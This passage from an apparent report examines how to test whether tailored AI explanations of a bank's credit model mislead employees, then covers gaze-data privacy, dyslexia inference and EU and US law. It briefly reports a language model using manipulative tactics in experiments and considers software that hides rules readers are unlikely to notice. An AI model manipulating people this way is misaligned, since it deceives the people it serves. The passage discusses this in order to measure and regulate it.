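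The study by Akbulut and colleagues is the strongest of the manipulation studies because it measured both the model's tactics and what people did afterwards, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. But they call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments change minds too. They didn't compare true conclusions with false ones, so a change of opinion doesn't show that the model had misled anyone. They also had no tailored condition and left highly personalised manipulation to future work. Outcomes differed significantly in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, so a bank with offices in several countries may find that a result from London doesn't hold in Mumbai.

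### What the test can miss

Small studies can miss serious harm. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of readers needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × (*v*₁ + *v*₂) / difference²

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of one reader's result in the two groups. For a single yes-or-no answer with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Version B's rise in the acceptance of false claims, from 30% to 50%, would show up with about 90 readers per group who each judged one false claim. The fall in the gap from 40 points to 35 would need about 2,500 who each judged one true and one false claim. Ten claims of each kind would reduce this to about 250 if every answer were independent.

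Effects on individual readers are far harder to measure. To detect that version A had raised one employee's gap from 40 points to 60, researchers would need about 145 true and 145 false claims with each explanation, or 580 answers from one person. Realistically, they can report results only for groups, such as people with low prior knowledge.

Language models can stand in for readers during development, when a team wants to find missing claims or try thousands of unusual profiles. They are unreliable for estimating how many people will believe something. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the simulated ones conversed differently. So simulated readers can distort both the software's behaviour and the measured response to it.

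Checking explanations against a fixed list of claims can't catch something the list's writer left out. Suppose the credit model makes more mistakes about people who have recently moved to the country, and the bank leaves this off the list. Every tailored explanation would pass the check but leave employees equally uninformed about the problem. Someone with different interests, such as an adviser who represents rejected applicants, should add to the list before the bank approves it. A prediction test on randomly chosen applications can also help. If many employees make the same mistake about newcomers, the list probably lacks a claim.

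Slow changes are the hardest to detect. Danry and colleagues measured belief in headlines only in the short term, and call for longer studies of repeated exposure. Suppose employees gradually come to trust the bank's software more, and their acceptance of false claims rises by one percentage point a month. A test after a week would find nothing, but a rate that began at 20% would reach 32% after a year. To detect this, the bank could give a randomly chosen group the generic explanation for the whole year and test everyone every few months, including on explanations from a source they haven't used before. If the employees with tailored explanations became worse at rejecting false claims from the new source too, the software would have weakened their habit of checking as well as raised their trust in the software.

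## Consent, privacy and law for gaze and reading data

Suppose the bank records employees' gaze as they read its explanations, to estimate how well they understand them. The same recording also contains information about each employee's health, first language and identity, some of which is much easier to extract than comprehension.

### What else gaze reveals

In EyeBench's *CopCo TYP* task, models judged from one passage whether a reader of Danish had a clinical diagnosis of dyslexia. The best result, the AUROC of 0.834 mentioned earlier, came from AhnCNN, which received only the position and duration of each fixation and the pupil size. On EyeBench's three comprehension datasets, AhnCNN scored between 0.497 and 0.516, about the same as guessing, and no model scored above 0.629. Reading speed alone reached only 0.566 on dyslexia, so a browser timer probably exposes far less than an eye tracker.

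AhnCNN scored 0.853 on readers who were not in its training data, so that score cannot come from identifying people whose diagnoses were in the data. It scored 0.749 when both the reader and the text were new.

Huber, Reich and Jäger (2026), in *Fixation Sequences as Time Series*, got better results on the same Danish recordings by adding features that describe the shape of the eyes' path over time. Their AUROC was 0.88 from one screen of text and 0.92 from all of a reader's screens. Without the non-native speakers, the AUROC from all screens rose to 0.99. They advise caution about these reader-level results because the study had only 53 readers, 18 of them with dyslexia.

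A detector this good would still make many mistakes in an ordinary workforce. Suppose 10% of 1,000 employees have dyslexia, and the detector correctly classifies 77.7% of people with dyslexia and 77.7% of those without it, in line with AhnCNN's balanced accuracy on new readers. It would flag about 78 employees with dyslexia and 201 without it. A manager who saw the flags would learn private information about the 78 and wrongly believe that the other 201 have dyslexia.

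Gaze also reflects how well people know a language. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* describes a score based on how closely someone's eye movements resemble those of native English readers. The score favoured people whose first language is closer to English, but its designers found a way to correct this bias. Earlier studies cited in the paper inferred readers' first languages from their gaze on English text, and an employer could treat a person's first language as a clue to national origin.

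People can also be identified from their gaze outside the laboratory. *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024) used headset recordings of 9,202 people following a jumping dot. With 20 seconds of data and a limit of one false acceptance in 50,000 attempts, the best system rejected the right person 2.4% of the time. Most of this accuracy depended on calibration data, which reflect the shape of each person's eyes. In a matched comparison, adding those data cut false rejections from 93.1% to 17.7%. A company that discards the calibration data therefore makes people much harder to identify, at least in this task, which did not involve reading.

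### Protections and what they leave exposed

The simplest protection is to run the estimator on the employee's own device, and LEXIC is small enough (166 KB) to run there. An employer that controls the device could still add a dyslexia detector in a software update, because LEXIC needs the same gaze measurements that AhnCNN uses to detect dyslexia. Lee and colleagues ran AhnCNN on a laptop in 0.14 milliseconds per passage.

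The device could pass on only a yes-or-no estimate of whether the reader understood each paragraph. A single estimate reveals little about who the reader is, but a long series shows who keeps failing to understand. If an employee with dyslexia gets more negative estimates than colleagues, a manager can notice the difference without a dyslexia detector. The estimate may also be what the employee most wants to hide from the bank.

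Deleting the raw recording helps protect privacy only if the software also deletes the data derived from it. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) tested this by trying to recognise 36 people from single frames at several stages of processing. They simulated a lensless camera, which produces images of the eye that people can't interpret.

| What the attacker obtains | People correctly identified |
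|---|---|
| Ordinary image of the eye | 97.7% |
| Simulated lensless image | 96.7% |
| 192 numbers computed from the lensless image | 94.3% |
| The same numbers compressed to eight | 93.2% |
| Exact gaze direction | 72.6% |
| Gaze direction rounded to one of 128 zones | 38.1% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 2.8% |

Compressing the data to eight numbers barely reduced identification, so people may still be identifiable if a bank deletes the images but keeps a compact summary. Rounding the gaze direction reduced identification much more. These figures probably overstate the long-term risk, because each person's data came from a single session. A summary of just the position and brightness of the eye image identified 95.5% of people, so the attack could exploit how the headset sat that day.

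Adding noise to gaze data partly protects people from being identified by it. Aziz and Komogortsev (2025), in *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder*, compress a gaze recording, add random noise to the compressed version and rebuild the recording from it. Among 105 people, this cut correct identification from 81.9% to 10.5%, well above the 0.95% expected from guessing. They suggest that the remaining identifying information may be in the timing of eye movements, such as reaction times, which their method doesn't disguise.

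At its strongest setting, the method shifted gaze positions by about one degree. That is acceptable for animating an avatar but too much for finding which phrase an employee missed.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be a method that adds noise to its results. For every set of possible results *S*, the method must satisfy

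Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, one person's participation can make any result at most about 11% more likely. In *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018), Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues applied differential privacy to summaries of the gaze of 20 people reading in virtual reality. The noise prevented re-identification and hid the readers' gender, but a classifier could still recognise the type of document. The survey *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023) describes later work that tried weaker guarantees, such as k-anonymity, which makes each record match several people.

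Differential privacy works well for a bank that wants to know which paragraph confuses most employees, but poorly for tailoring to an individual, because it hides what is particular to one person. Suppose the device randomly reverses some yes-or-no estimates to satisfy the guarantee with ε = 1. It then passes on the original estimate 73% of the time, which lowers an estimator's balanced accuracy from 59% to 54%.

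Operating systems can also withhold gaze data from apps. Apple's Vision Pro headset highlights whatever the wearer looks at, but apps receive only what the wearer selects with a tap of the fingers. This prevents outside apps from secretly estimating comprehension from gaze, but it also prevents tutoring apps from doing so openly, unless the system computes an estimate and shares it with the wearer's permission.

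Other data can undo these protections. *Exploring the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (2024) found that disguising gaze did little to prevent identification when head and hand movements were left unchanged. Encryption serves a different purpose, keeping data from whoever stores them. *Secure Storage and Privacy-Preserving Scanpath Comparison via Garbled Circuits in Eye Tracking* (2026) presents a way to compare two people's eye movements in encrypted form, but whoever receives the result still learns how similar the movements are.

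### The EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

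Estimating comprehension is not such a technique, but using the estimate to hide the rule whose absence an employee is least likely to notice could be. The harm need not fall on the employee, and a rejected applicant's loss might count if it were serious enough. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to disability, among other things, in ways that distort behaviour and cause significant harm. It could apply to software that detects dyslexia and then relies on the reader's difficulty with a dense paragraph.

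The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which don't bind courts, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Persuasion can appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. A tailored explanation that discloses the tailoring and keeps every required claim should count as lawful persuasion.

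Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which under the Act include data about behavioural characteristics even if the data can't identify anyone. Gaze data probably qualify, but the content of a typed answer doesn't. Whether a reader can answer a question about a text is not an emotion, so a system that estimates comprehension is probably outside the ban.

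The guidelines' example of online exams supports this reading. A school may use eye tracking to see where students look, for instance to detect unauthorised material, but not to detect anxiety. The guidelines also treat emotion recognition used to infer students' interest and attention as prohibited. Mind-wandering detectors, and systems that add a summary when engagement drops, are therefore at serious legal risk in European schools. Confusion is a borderline case, because many psychologists class it as an emotion. A designer would be safer training the estimator on test answers than on reports of feeling confused.

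A lawful estimator can still be "high-risk" under the Act, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Annex III lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning. A school's system that estimates comprehension to choose the next lesson closely fits this description. The same annex lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, which could cover the bank even though it is not an educational institution. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption for minor tasks.

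These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). For the uses in Annex III, including education and employment, the new date is 2 December 2027. The bans on manipulation and emotion recognition already apply.

### Data protection and neural data

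The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever the bank can link gaze, scrolling or answers to an employee. A comprehension estimate is therefore personal data, and the bank needs a legal basis for making it. The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data, which include biometric data only if the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. If the estimator is never used to recognise the reader, its data falls outside that biometric category, even if the data would make recognition possible.

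Health data are a special category whatever they are used for, and a dyslexia flag would probably count as health data. In a 2022 judgment (C-184/20), the EU's Court of Justice held that data can belong to a special category when they reveal sensitive information indirectly. It is less clear whether this covers gaze recordings from which nobody has yet inferred dyslexia. A cautious bank would treat them as special category data.

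The planned Digital Fairness Act could add rules on manipulative design and unfair personalisation. The Commission consulted the public between July and October 2025, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would create no duties until Parliament and the member states adopt it. Because the planned law concerns consumers, it might protect a customer reading about a rejected loan but probably not the bank's employee.

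UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers brain recordings and also other data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states, so it plausibly applies to estimating comprehension from gaze. It advises against non-therapeutic uses on children and warns against monitoring employees' productivity. It does not legally bind governments.

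By the end of 2025, four US states had passed laws on neural data, and most of them leave gaze out:

- California covers measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A camera records the eye's movement and not the nerve signals behind it, so gaze probably falls outside.
- Montana excludes the physical effects of neural activity, and names pupil dilation as an example.
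- Connecticut's law, in force since July 2026, covers only measurements of the central nervous system.
- Colorado has a wider definition, but the data must be used or intended for identification, which a comprehension estimate is not.

A system that also recorded brain activity would fall under at least the first three. The legal distinction therefore depends on the sensor, even when two systems estimate the same thing about the same reader.

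### Consent at school and at work

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if it is free, specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it. An employee whose manager asks to record their gaze may fear that refusing would look uncooperative. In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board therefore considers consent unlikely to be free for most data processing at work, except where refusing has no adverse consequences.

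Consent may not be valid when a school asks for it. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality 200,000 kronor after a school used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 students. Their guardians had agreed, but the authority rejected that consent because students depend on their school.

An employer or school can rely on another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest or a public task, but it must then show that the processing is necessary. This is hard to show for gaze data, because asking the reader a question about the applicant with a fifteen-year credit history gives much better evidence of comprehension and doesn't record anything that could reveal dyslexia.

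It is difficult to get specific, informed consent to gaze recording. Steil and colleagues point out that people don't consciously control most of their eye movements and can't remember them afterwards, so they can't review what they disclosed. In their survey of 124 people, most would share gaze data to detect learning and reading skills. Most would refuse if the service could also infer their identity, gender or race, and most did not want companies to own the data. The respondents were mainly young and highly educated, so the proportions may differ in other groups. But the answers suggest that consent to a comprehension estimate does not cover everything else that could be inferred from the recording.

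Even if employees who refuse get the standard explanation, they have a real choice only if managers can't learn who refused, because a refusal can itself reveal private information. Suppose 10 of 100 employees have dyslexia, and eight of them refuse because they worry about exposure. Nine of the other 90 also refuse. A manager who sees the list of refusals, but no eye-tracking data, can infer that each person on it has a 47% chance of having dyslexia, up from 10%.
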